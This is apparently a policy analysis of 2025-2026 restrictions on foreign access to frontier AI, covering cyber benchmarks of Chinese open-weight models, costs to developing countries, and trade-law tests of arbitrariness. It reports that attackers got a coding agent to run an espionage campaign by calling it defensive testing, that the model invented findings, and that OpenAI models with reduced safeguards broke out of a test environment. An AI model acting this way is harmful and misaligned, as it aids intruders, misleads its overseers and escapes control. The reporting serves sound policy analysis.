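The clearest evidence that frontier models help attackers is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the operators built a framework around Anthropic's coding agent and told the model the work was defensive security testing. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It scouted networks, exploited flaws, collected passwords, moved between machines and sorted the stolen data, while people stepped in at only a few decision points.

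The attackers got into only a small number of the roughly thirty organisations they targeted. The model also overstated its findings and invented some of them, so people had to check its work. But models have improved quickly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in March 2026 that in eighteen months the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated corporate attack to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. A month later, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK's AI Security Institute had yet measured, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

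The 2025 campaign supports monitoring users more than it supports restricting access by nationality. Anthropic already excluded customers in China when the group used its model, and it caught the group because the model ran on Anthropic's servers. If the group had downloaded an equally good model, no developer would have been able to notice.

Restrictions may also slow rivals who train their models on the answers of American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. If these claims are right, they weaken the objection that foreigners can get something similar elsewhere, because the substitute would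 itself depend on access to the American original. However, a developer can look for the heavy use that distillation requires without cutting off ordinary customers, such as a bank that wants loan applications summarised.

The case for guarding a model's weights is that a theft couldn't be undone and the thief could run the model without classifiers or monitoring. But remote users don't receive the weights, so cutting them off does little to prevent theft. The Diffusion Rule addressed this risk more directly by requiring secure storage for weights held abroad.

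The last argument is that defenders need a head start. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working on its own, found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. If everyone had received the model on the same day, attackers could have used those flaws before Microsoft or Apple fixed them. UK AISI calls the time before open models catch up "preparation time". Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that AI is already finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If so, many flaws may remain unfixed after a head start of a few months, though defenders would be worse off without it.

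### How good was Kimi K3?

Any denial has to pass the test of **foreign availability**, which it fails if the people denied an item can get an equivalent from another source. In July 2026, the obvious candidate for an equivalent was Kimi K3. UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it together and published the results on 23 July, a week after the model's release, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

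One test was ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. The benchmark tracks the model's progress through several stages, from crashing the program to "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

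The other test, called The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed on the simulated network | 17 of 32 on average | 28.5 of 32 on average |
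| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The best open-weight model before Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored 24 percent and reached step 11 on the network.

An attacker can partly make up for an unreliable model by trying again. If each attempt at the network had an independent 10 percent chance of success, ten attempts would give at least one success about two-thirds of the time:

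1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

Retrying would help less with ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 never reached the final stage. It would also help less in a real company, which, unlike the simulated network, would have defenders who could notice the failed attempts. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security firm Irregular also found that Kimi K3 had no verified successes on the hardest set of tasks, though it was clearly better than GLM-5.2 at long attacks.

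UK AISI and CAISI ran the American models with their usual safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capabilities. This is the right comparison for an official who fears that someone will bypass the safeguards, as Amazon reported doing with Fable 5. But the comparison overstates what an ordinary criminal would lose by switching to Kimi K3, because the public versions of the American models block many hacking requests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

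GLM-5.2 was equally permissive. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that it refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks it was given. A weaker model that always complies may be more useful to an attacker who cannot get around the safeguards on American models.

### The model that caught up with Mythos

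Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on 8 December that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level on the institute's new simulated networks, which have stronger security than the older ones.

Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that the Chinese model, K3.1 Pro, completed the full attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close. Differences this small could easily be chance, so the results don't show that K3.1 Pro is better. K3.1 Pro refused nothing, and each successful attack cost about $42.

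The strongest closed models had improved by then. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could break into the institute's hardest network, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both done so. The gap between open and closed models has stayed roughly the same, while the attacks that anyone can run have become more serious.

### How long is a denial worth anything?

UK AISI measures how far open models trail closed ones by finding the earlier closed model that performs most like a given open model, then counting the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On long simulated attacks, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The institute therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

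Epoch AI gets a similar figure from its own index of hacking ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that GLM-5.3 performs at the level closed models reached six to seven months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro also fits the pattern, because its weights came out about five months after Mythos 5.

A denial loses most of its value once an equivalent model is available to download:

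useful life of a denial = gap between closed and open models − age of the model when the denial begins

The letter to Anthropic came three days after the models' release. Even if the Commerce Department had never lifted the order, it would have kept this level of hacking ability from foreigners for only about five months. The order lasted 18 days, and Anthropic's own choice of partners kept Mythos 5 restricted for the rest of those five months.

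A government could keep outsiders permanently a few months behind by restricting each new model, but it would need to lift the restrictions on older ones. If the order on Mythos 5 were still in force, it would mainly affect customers who obey the law, since attackers could download K3.1 Pro. The Diffusion Rule addressed this by exempting a closed model once the best open-weight model was at least as capable. Mythos 5 would have qualified for that exemption in November if judged only on its hacking ability.

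These estimates assume that Chinese developers keep publishing their best models. If China withheld these models, criminals might have to wait longer. China's intelligence services presumably would not, since they could ask a Chinese developer for a model before its release. American restrictions are therefore likely to delay criminals longer than the state hackers who most worry American officials.

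### What defenders and sellers lose

A restriction can deprive defenders of tools as well as attackers. When Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 in June, the Glasswing partners lost the tool they were using to find flaws, and even the approved American organisations waited two weeks to get it back. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) cites a letter from cybersecurity experts opposing the ban. The security specialist Katie Moussouris called the ban harmful to defenders, according to The Executive Brief's *Trump export control order forced Anthropic to disband Mythos derivative Fable 5*.

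The risk to foreign defenders extends beyond those two weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, so a country that can lose it overnight has a security problem even when the service is working. Defenders in poorer states have fewer ways to replace it. Woodward and Rogoyski also concede that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords. This limits what defenders lose for now, as well as what anyone gains by denying attackers the newest model.

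Access restrictions may drive customers away. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, points out that the order undercut the administration's own campaign to sell American AI abroad. CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor* describes allies as "spooked", particularly European leaders who were already uneasy about depending on American technology. Sakana, a Japanese competitor, has marketed a model as free of export-control risk, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*.

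This is good evidence of alarm but weak evidence that customers left. Many buyers were turning to Chinese models anyway. The House Homeland Security Committee found them widely used across the American economy and attributed this to cost, customisation and near-frontier performance. UK AISI calculated that, at list prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A bank in Nairobi would see similar price differences for loan summaries and could switch because of them without having heard of the June letter.

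The order may still have pushed some customers toward Chinese models. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of betting on the most advanced models may be losing ground to cheaper open models. If a Chinese model is nearly as good and much cheaper, the risk of suddenly losing access to an American one gives a customer another reason to choose it. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that Washington has leverage only while American models are far enough ahead to make access to them worth having. Repeated cut-offs would encourage foreign customers to invest in closing that gap.

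Customers who leave may also move to services where nobody can monitor them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards informal channels and providers outside Western rules. It cites a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that staff were using prohibited AI tools. The survey concerned workplace bans, which are far easier to evade than an order that switches a model off at its source. But the paper's broader point applies to the espionage campaign, which Anthropic could not have detected if the model had been running on someone else's servers.

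### Encryption and satellite navigation

Controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods (Sherman, 2026, *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*). The best-known example is encryption. In the 1990s, the United States generally let companies export encryption software only if it used short keys, often of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values (2^40), and in 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days by trying them on about 120 workstations. Each extra bit doubles the work, so no one had nearly enough computing power to break the 128-bit keys that Americans could use.

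Foreigners could get strong encryption despite the US export restrictions, for example from PGP, a free program that the American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released in 1991. Most of the people left with weak protection were ordinary customers of American software. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that attackers could still force many browsers and websites to fall back on the old "export-grade" encryption.

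The comparison works well for open weights, which anyone can copy as easily as PGP, but badly for a model that stays on its developer's servers. A competent programmer could write strong encryption from a published paper, but nobody can rebuild Mythos 5 without a huge number of chips. Encryption also mainly protects its user, whereas a hacking model can directly harm other people, so the case for some kind of control is stronger.

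Satellite navigation is the usual example of a restriction that drove customers to build a rival. The US military deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, a policy called Selective Availability, so receivers could be wrong by about 100 metres. Users got round this by placing a receiver at a known location, measuring the error and broadcasting a correction. The government's own Coast Guard ran a network of these stations. President Clinton ended the policy in May 2000. *GPS and the Limits of Control* (Porteous and Kaplan, 2026), which draws on the history of GPS for lessons about AI, reports that about 6 billion people now use it every day.

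European governments approved their own system, Galileo, in 2002, two years after the full civilian signal became freely available. They had industrial motives, but they also wanted a service that the American military could not degrade or switch off, and the end of the restriction did not remove that reason. The June order may have a similar effect, because foreign customers now know that Washington can do the same again.

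However, Galileo only had to match a fairly stable standard of accuracy. A European rival to Claude or GPT would have to keep up with models that improve every few months, at ever greater cost. Galileo also took until 2016 to offer its first services, while a customer who lost Fable 5 could switch to a Chinese model the same day. Most countries would therefore probably replace American AI with someone else's model rather than build their own. Another difference from GPS favours restricting AI. GPS operators cannot tell who is receiving their one-way broadcast, whereas an AI developer can at least see which accounts use its model and what they ask.

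### When a few months are worth having

In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, the trade scholar Reinsch compares the contest with China to a marathon. A runner can win by going faster or by tripping the other competitor, and Reinsch says going faster has always been the better choice. This is reasonable advice about a long rivalry, but it doesn't address the case of an official who wants a few weeks to patch government computers. A delay can be very valuable if someone uses it to fix a flaw that would otherwise have let attackers in.

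Project Glasswing was designed to give defenders such a delay, and the June order interrupted it. A pause to harden national security systems helps only if the people hardening them have good tools. The exemption of 26 June returned those tools to approved American organisations, but foreign companies that maintain the same widely used software still had to wait.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can also work at particular points in the supply chain. Chips are the most promising of these. Controls on chips could slow the training of the next open model and so widen the gap between open and closed models, while controls on customers only make use of the existing gap.

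Gomes doubts that chip controls are enough and points to DeepSeek, which produced a strong open model in January 2025 despite severe limits on its hardware. Smugglers also get some chips through. By December 2025, the US Justice Department had broken up a network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors in under a year. At around $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, or 5 percent of a typical frontier cluster. One network of this size would not sustain a frontier developer, but there may be others that nobody has caught.

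Some of the risk arises inside the companies that build the models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test environment, had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the decision to remove the safeguards and the failure to isolate the test properly. A ban on foreign users would not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI was running the models internally.

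## Do the restrictions fall hardest on developing countries?

Restrictions on AI probably disadvantage developing countries, mainly because these countries have little influence over the rules and few ways to replace what they lose. The 2025 tiers favoured rich countries, but many rich countries missed the top tier too. In the poorest countries, so few people use frontier models that losing them would change little at first. Electricity, cost, language and skills limit AI use there more than export rules do.

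### Rich and poor countries in the 2025 tiers

Developing countries here are those the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income. They have 6.8 billion people, according to the bank's *World Development Report 2026*. The table below matches the Diffusion Rule's tiers with the income classification in force when the rule appeared in January 2025. It omits Venezuela, which was in the bottom tier but had no income classification, and all dependent territories except Macau.

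| Tier | High-income | Middle-income | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 43 | 93 | 17 |
| Bottom | 3 | 12 | 9 |

No developing country was in the top tier. About a third of low-income countries were in the bottom tier, compared with 5 percent of high-income ones (Russia, Macau and, formally, Cyprus). The bottom tier was based on American arms embargoes, many of which date from wars in poor countries such as Somalia, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A university in Kinshasa would probably have been unable to get advanced chips because of an embargo unrelated to AI.

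However, wealth alone did not get a country into the top tier. More than twice as many high-income countries were in the middle tier as in the top one, and Switzerland and Singapore had the same national cap as Kenya. The cap would also have mattered more to these richer countries than to most poor ones. Running the 50,000 processors it allowed would take 65 to 90 megawatts at the power consumption of a typical frontier cluster. Isambard-AI, the main system in Britain's public AI computing, draws about 5 megawatts, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A low-income country therefore seems unlikely to run enough chips to reach the cap by 2027. The cap was a bigger threat to countries with large computing plans, such as India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

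The lists of trusted partners from 2026 are too incomplete for a similar count. The best-known members of Project Glasswing are American, as were the organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June. India, a lower-middle-income country, is the clearest exception. The Wire, an Indian news site, cites an NDTV Profit report that in early June, days before the order to Anthropic, India joined a select group of countries with access to Mythos Preview.

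Four of the five countries singled out by the November rule on foreign data centres are middle-income: Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. The rule singled them out because of the risk of diversion, not their income, but it still puts extra conditions on some of the developing countries that have done best at attracting data centres.

### Who has the computing power?

The United States and China together host 86 percent of the world's data-centre capacity, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025). Only 32 countries have the very large data centres that AI cloud services need (*The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information*, 2026). The World Bank expects five American companies to spend about $775 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, nearly twice South Africa's annual economic output.

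Africa has more than 140 commercial data centres, but most are in Nigeria, South Africa, Egypt and Kenya. South Africa alone has 64. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) describes how African companies and researchers have had to rent computing power in Europe or the United States, which slows their software, makes sending data more expensive and exposes them to foreign law. If the Nairobi bank downloaded an open model but ran it on a rented American server, it would still depend on an American company to keep the server running.

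A shortage of local chips makes a restriction harder to get around. A German company that lost access to an American model could rent servers in Germany and run an open model within days. A company in Malawi might have to find a foreign host first, pay in dollars, and rely on a weaker internet connection.

### Who uses AI?

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a strong correlation between GDP and the share of working-age people using AI in 147 economies. It estimated that share from Microsoft's data on its own products, adjusted for how many people have computers and phones. By early 2026, the share was 27.5 percent in the Global North and 15.4 percent in the Global South, and the gap was widening, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). South Africa, at 23.1 percent, ranked 46th of the 147 economies, the technology site IT-Online reports.

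These averages hide how little the poorest countries use AI. The World Bank gives the share of internet users who had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025:

| Country income group | Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| High | nearly 25% |
| Upper-middle | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle | 4.7% |
| Low | 0.7% |

In low-income countries, only about 27 percent of people are online at all, a figure that *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) takes from the UN's telecommunications agency. Combining the two figures gives a rough estimate of the share of the whole population using ChatGPT:

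0.27 × 0.007 ≈ 0.2%

That is about one person in 500. If every American model had gone offline that month, far more people would have noticed in Germany than in Malawi. Use has grown since then.

Businesses in middle-income countries are more exposed. In the World Bank's survey of India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, about a fifth of small firms used AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. But the survey covered only registered firms with at least five employees, and most people in poorer countries work in smaller businesses.

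In the poorest countries, restrictions would do more harm later than at first. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth this decade by 2.4 percentage points a year in advanced economies but only 0.8 in developing ones. The Bank attributes about two-thirds of the gap in productivity gains to slower adoption. A restriction that made companies hesitate to build on AI could therefore do lasting harm even in a country where few people use it today. This assumes that these countries need frontier models, which is doubtful for many of the uses the Bank describes.

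### Defending a country with weaker tools

Losing access to the newest models could do the most harm in cybersecurity. Woodward and Rogoyski start from research on "trailing-edge" organisations, such as an underfunded hospital with old software. AI makes the hospital's attackers more capable, but the hospital lacks the money and staff to use AI to defend itself. They argue that a whole country can be in the same position if price, poor infrastructure or another government's export decision cuts its defenders off from models as good as the attackers'.

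The argument is that defenders lose more from the restrictions than attackers do. Skilled labour used to limit how many attacks criminals could carry out, and AI is removing that limit. Attackers can still get strong models by downloading open ones or opening ordinary commercial accounts, while defenders in government or banking mostly have to obey the restrictions.

Poor and middle-income countries have reason to worry about this. In 2022, a ransomware campaign led Costa Rica, then an upper-middle-income country, to declare a national emergency. The World Bank warns that old computer systems and a limited ability to detect attacks leave developing countries more vulnerable to criminals using AI. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a 2024 IBM study in which organisations that used defensive AI extensively saved over $2 million per breach on average. Those organisations may also have had better security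 in other ways, so AI probably doesn't explain the whole saving.

Woodward and Rogoyski concede that much defensive work does not need a frontier model. An older or open model can sort through security logs, review code and help decide which flaws to fix first. They also think a country short of money would almost certainly gain more from basic security than from training its own model.

Price and infrastructure already keep frontier AI out of reach for most low-income countries, so export restrictions change less for them. Restrictions make the most difference to countries that can afford frontier tools and have people who know how to use them. India, Brazil and Kenya fit that description better than the Central African Republic does, and so do rich countries without a frontier developer, such as the United Kingdom. The trailing-defender argument is therefore only partly about development.

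### Obstacles that export rules do not cause

The June shutdown is weak evidence of bias against poor countries, since Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans. Some of the loudest complaints came from rich allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. In Canada, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026) described "shockwaves" through the technology industry. When access to Mythos 5 began to return, banks in Toronto and Nairobi both had to wait.

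Access to frontier models does not guarantee that people will use them, either. The United Arab Emirates has the highest rate of AI use in Microsoft's data, at 70.1 percent, although it was in the middle tier for chips. The United States, which had the best access, ranked 21st, at 31.3 percent.

Language seems to affect AI use a good deal. Microsoft partly credits better performance in Asian languages for the rapid growth in AI use in Asia during early 2026, when South Korea, Thailand and Japan moved up the most. A model that works poorly in Hausa or Amharic will attract few speakers of those languages even if no government restricts it.

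Firms in the six developing countries most often told the World Bank that a lack of knowledge and the cost kept them from using AI or using more of it. Governments in poorer countries pointed to missing skills and poor connectivity in frontline services, and to bad or missing data in back offices. Some barriers would remain even if every export control were lifted. In sub-Saharan Africa in 2024, 32 percent of rural schools had no regular electricity, 68 percent had no consistent internet access, and 89 percent of ten-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text.

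Many of the most useful tools are also far from the frontier. In Ghana, a mathematics tutor called Rori works by text message on basic phones. It produced nearly a year's worth of learning over eight months, at about $5 per student. Nuru, an app that can diagnose diseased leaves offline, did better than agricultural advisers. The World Bank recommends that most developing countries adapt tools like these rather than try to build frontier models.

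Restrictions can still do harm despite this evidence. A village school may lack electricity, but a commercial bank in the capital already has power, staff and customers, so a foreign government's decision may well be the biggest remaining threat to its AI services. As more organisations overcome the basic obstacles, more will be in the bank's position.

### Who gets a say?

Developing countries are largely absent from the bodies that discuss AI rules. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, cites a count in which 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of seven major international AI initiatives, including those of the G7 and the OECD. Many of these countries supply minerals for AI hardware or workers who moderate content.

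A seat in these forums would not give a country control over American or Chinese exports, because the United States and China set their own export controls. Washington surprised its allies in June too, but rich allies have more chances to bargain. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that the G7, whose members are all high-income countries, discussed "trusted partner" access to American models at its summit in France that month. As the summit ended, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, invited every country to join a global AI cooperation organisation that China was setting up.

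India showed that a large developing country can also bargain. On 25 June, the day before the first exemptions, the Times of India reported that the Indian government said Washington would not abruptly deny India access to AI. The newspaper also described "sensitive" talks between the two countries over Fable. Both reports appear in OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026). India has a huge market and strategic value to Washington, so its success is weak evidence of how Kenya or Bolivia would fare.

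The shutdown also started an argument within India. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes proposals for an annual fund of 500 billion rupees, about $5 billion, and calls to use open and Chinese models. According to Outlook Business' *US blocks foreign access to advanced AI models*, Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of the Tata Group, wanted India to concentrate on building applications rather than compete at the frontier. Applications are likely to bring more benefit per rupee, but one built on a single foreign model can stop working overnight.

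*No longer a fable, not a myth either*, an analysis on the Nigerian news site News Times, is closer to the sovereignty camp. It argues that countries that want strategic autonomy can no longer rely on buying AI services abroad when they need them, and should have their own computing power, models and research. This advice suits Nigeria better than most of its neighbours, because Nigeria already has one of Africa's larger data-centre industries.

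The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders*, from a journal based in Egypt, makes a moral case against broad restrictions. It draws on three philosophers:

- Aaron James holds that trade should offer fair gains to everyone who takes part. Restrictions aimed at China can tilt the field against poor countries that were already behind.
- Laura Valentini holds that coercive economic systems can violate equal respect for persons. A country that controls AI infrastructure alone can coerce everyone who depends on it.
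- Charles Beitz holds that economic interdependence creates duties of justice. If AI becomes as necessary as energy, countries should share access to it fairly.

The argument from fair gains needs evidence that the restrictions have harmed poor countries, and low rates of AI use suggest that the harm has been small so far. The argument from coercion is harder to dismiss, because a government can have power over another country without using it. The article also overstates the Diffusion Rule by describing it as a limit on who could use frontier models, when the rule did not restrict remote access. But the article's concern about API access, which it considered the most effective point of control, was well founded. It also accepts that some restrictions are justified and that access helps most where institutions can use it well.

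### What a cut-off country can do

The cheapest protection is to have a second supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two, preferably one American and one Chinese, to keep an open model in reserve, and to test switching between them regularly. For the Nairobi bank, this would mean opening another account and paying engineers to make its software work with both models. The World Bank gives similar advice to governments and points to Brazil's Pix and India's UPI, payment networks that banks and apps can join or leave without anyone having to rebuild the system.

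Running an open model locally costs more, though a small one can work on a laptop or phone. For Kimi K3, Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors. At about $30,000 each, the processors alone would cost:

64 × $30,000 ≈ $1.9 million

The chips would also draw around 100 kilowatts at the rate of a typical frontier cluster. A large bank or a finance ministry could pay for this, but a rural hospital could not. This assumes the buyer can get the chips, as buyers in most developing countries outside the embargoed and high-risk groups generally can under present US rules.

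A national system for sensitive government work is a much larger commitment. A $100 million system, within the range Woodward and Rogoyski estimate, would cost about 0.02 percent of South Africa's annual economic output. In Rwanda, the only low-income country with a published AI strategy, it would cost about 0.7 percent. Adapting an open model to a national language costs much less, under $10 million per model. Testing models and training people to run them would add tens of millions of dollars a year.

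Larger middle-income countries might train their own models. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) examines whether Brazil and Mexico could do this with older chips, running them for longer to make up for their lower speed. Using older chips would reduce the need for the newest American processors. However, they use more electricity and cost more for the same amount of computation, so the approach is better suited to building a modest national model than to competing with OpenAI.

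Smaller countries can share the expense. If ten governments split a $100 million system equally, each would pay $10 million. The African Union is already working on jointly financed regional data centres, according to the World Bank. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends that development banks help pay for computing time in low- and middle-income countries. It also calls for published eligibility criteria, and for contracts that bar the operator from locking users in or taking their data. Countries sharing a system would still have to agree on where to put the machines and who goes first when demand is high.

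Neither a national nor a shared data centre ends dependence on foreign suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70 percent involved a foreign partner, usually an American one. A government that leaves an American cloud service often buys American chips instead. Owning the chips is still an improvement, because installed chips keep working after a new restriction, while a cloud account may not.

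The remaining option is to negotiate a guarantee of access. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to seek published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for partners, and remedies if access stops. Negotiating costs little money, but a powerful supplier may ask for political concessions. The United Arab Emirates secured a framework for a very large AI campus by accepting American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

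| Option | Rough cost | Who can probably afford it |
|---|---|---|
| Second supplier | Another account and some engineering | Most organisations that already use AI |
| Large open model run locally | About $2 million for chips, plus power and staff | Large banks, and ministries in many countries |
| National system for government work | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Most middle-income countries, few low-income ones |
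| Shared regional system | The same or more, divided among members | Low-income countries with outside finance |
| Negotiated guarantee | Political and commercial concessions | Countries with something the supplier wants |

Some developing countries have more bargaining power than their AI industries alone would give them. Developing countries account for about half of world exports of the products used to build AI systems, according to the World Bank. China is the largest exporter among them, followed by Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. A country that neither makes hardware nor offers a large market would do better to negotiate as part of a regional group. Even then, a government that guaranteed access might not keep its promise, so the country would still need a model it could run itself.

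## What would make a restriction non-arbitrary?

A restriction on access to AI is non-arbitrary if it follows a published standard, rests on evidence that others can test, comes with notice and reasons, treats like cases alike, goes no further than necessary, and is open to independent review. None of the main restrictions since 2025 fully meets these six conditions, and the June 2026 letter to Anthropic met almost none. The conditions come from a theory of power in political philosophy and from trade law, which has banned arbitrary discrimination since the 1940s.

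### Power that its subjects do not control

In everyday speech, an arbitrary decision is a random one, but philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) are more interested in arbitrary power. Their usual example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never interfere, but he could at any time, and the slave could do nothing about it. These philosophers call this domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many theories of domination involve power without control or limits, and that domination comes in degrees.

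In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, the republican philosopher Philip Pettit considers three kinds of reason for calling a state legitimate: its benefits, its merits, and its relation to the will of its people. He prefers the third and argues that people escape domination only if they control the power they live under. On this view, a restriction could make everyone safer and still be arbitrary.

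The Nairobi bank's position is like the slave's, though far milder. If it used Fable 5, it got the service back after 19 days, but it still depends on decisions in Washington that it cannot influence. CSIS made a similar point about the Diffusion Rule's middle tier, saying that countries with money to spend would resent that their AI ambitions "depend on Washington's goodwill".

However, Pettit's chapter is about a state's power over its own residents. A Kenyan bank has no control over the Commerce Department, whereas American voters have some. Applied unchanged to foreigners, the theory would make every export control arbitrary, even one on nerve gas, because foreign buyers never control the seller's government. Other republicans set a lower standard, under which power stops being arbitrary once impartial rules constrain it from outside, even if the people affected did not write the rules.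 This standard is more useful for judging export controls because a government could meet it.

The theory can also apply to companies. Weymouth's *Digital Disintegration* describes a handful of firms that control access to technology beyond the reach of domestic regulation and multilateral oversight. These firms have less power over customers who can easily switch to a competitor.

### The trade-law clause

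The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on trade in goods, lets governments depart from its rules for certain purposes, such as protecting health or conserving natural resources. But under Article XX, reproduced in the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT*, a government must not apply such a measure as "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail", or as a disguised restriction on trade.

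Bartels explains that the same clause appears in the parallel treaty on services, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), and has decided a number of disputes. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, counts twelve cases in which a government's defence failed because of it. Southeast Asian governments used almost the same words in ASEAN's *General and Security Exceptions* (2025), part of a new goods agreement.

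The clause is about how a government applies a measure, not its purpose. In the dispute described below, the United States argued that treating countries differently was justifiable if the difference served the measure's legitimate goal. The WTO's judges rejected this. They assess the goal at an earlier stage, and a good goal cannot then excuse unfair application. By the same reasoning, "national security" might explain why the Diffusion Rule limited chip exports, but not why it put Spain in the top tier and Portugal in the middle one.

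### Shrimp and turtles

Sea turtles can drown in the nets of shrimp trawlers, but a turtle excluder device fitted inside the net lets them escape. In 1987 the United States issued regulations requiring its trawlers to protect turtles, mainly by using these devices. Two years later, Congress passed Section 609, which banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that could harm turtles. A country could avoid the ban if American officials certified that it protected turtles about as well as the United States did, or that its fishing posed no threat to them.

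Howse (2002), in *The Appellate Body Rulings in the Shrimp/Turtle Case*, recounts that the State Department at first applied the law only around the Caribbean and gave the fourteen countries there three years to adapt. After environmental groups sued, an American court ordered the government in December 1995 to apply the ban worldwide from 1 May 1996, which left all other exporters four months to adapt. India later estimated that it had about 47,000 mechanised nets.

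India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand brought a joint complaint. In 1998 it reached the WTO's Appellate Body, the organisation's highest tribunal, which accepted the law's aim and general design. The turtles were endangered, American fishermen had to follow similar rules, and the ban exempted shrimp harvested without danger to turtles, such as farmed shrimp. But the Appellate Body found that the United States had applied the law in an unjustifiable and arbitrary way.

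The Appellate Body gave several reasons for calling the discrimination unjustifiable. American officials in practice demanded essentially the same programme as their own, whatever the local conditions. They even turned away shrimp caught with approved devices if the country of origin lacked a certificate. The United States had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but had not seriously tried to negotiate with the four complainants. It had also given the Caribbean countries more time and more help with the technology than it gave the complainants. The American government argued that a court had set the short deadline, but the Appellate Body held the United States responsible for the acts of its courts too.

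The discrimination was arbitrary partly because the standard was so rigid, and partly because of how officials made decisions. An applicant country had no formal opportunity to be heard or to answer the case against it. Officials gave no written reasons and did not notify countries of refusals, so a country had to check the published list to see whether its name was missing. It could not appeal a refusal. The Appellate Body called the process "singularly informal and casual" and added that a government relying on an exception to its treaty promises should be especially careful to follow due process.

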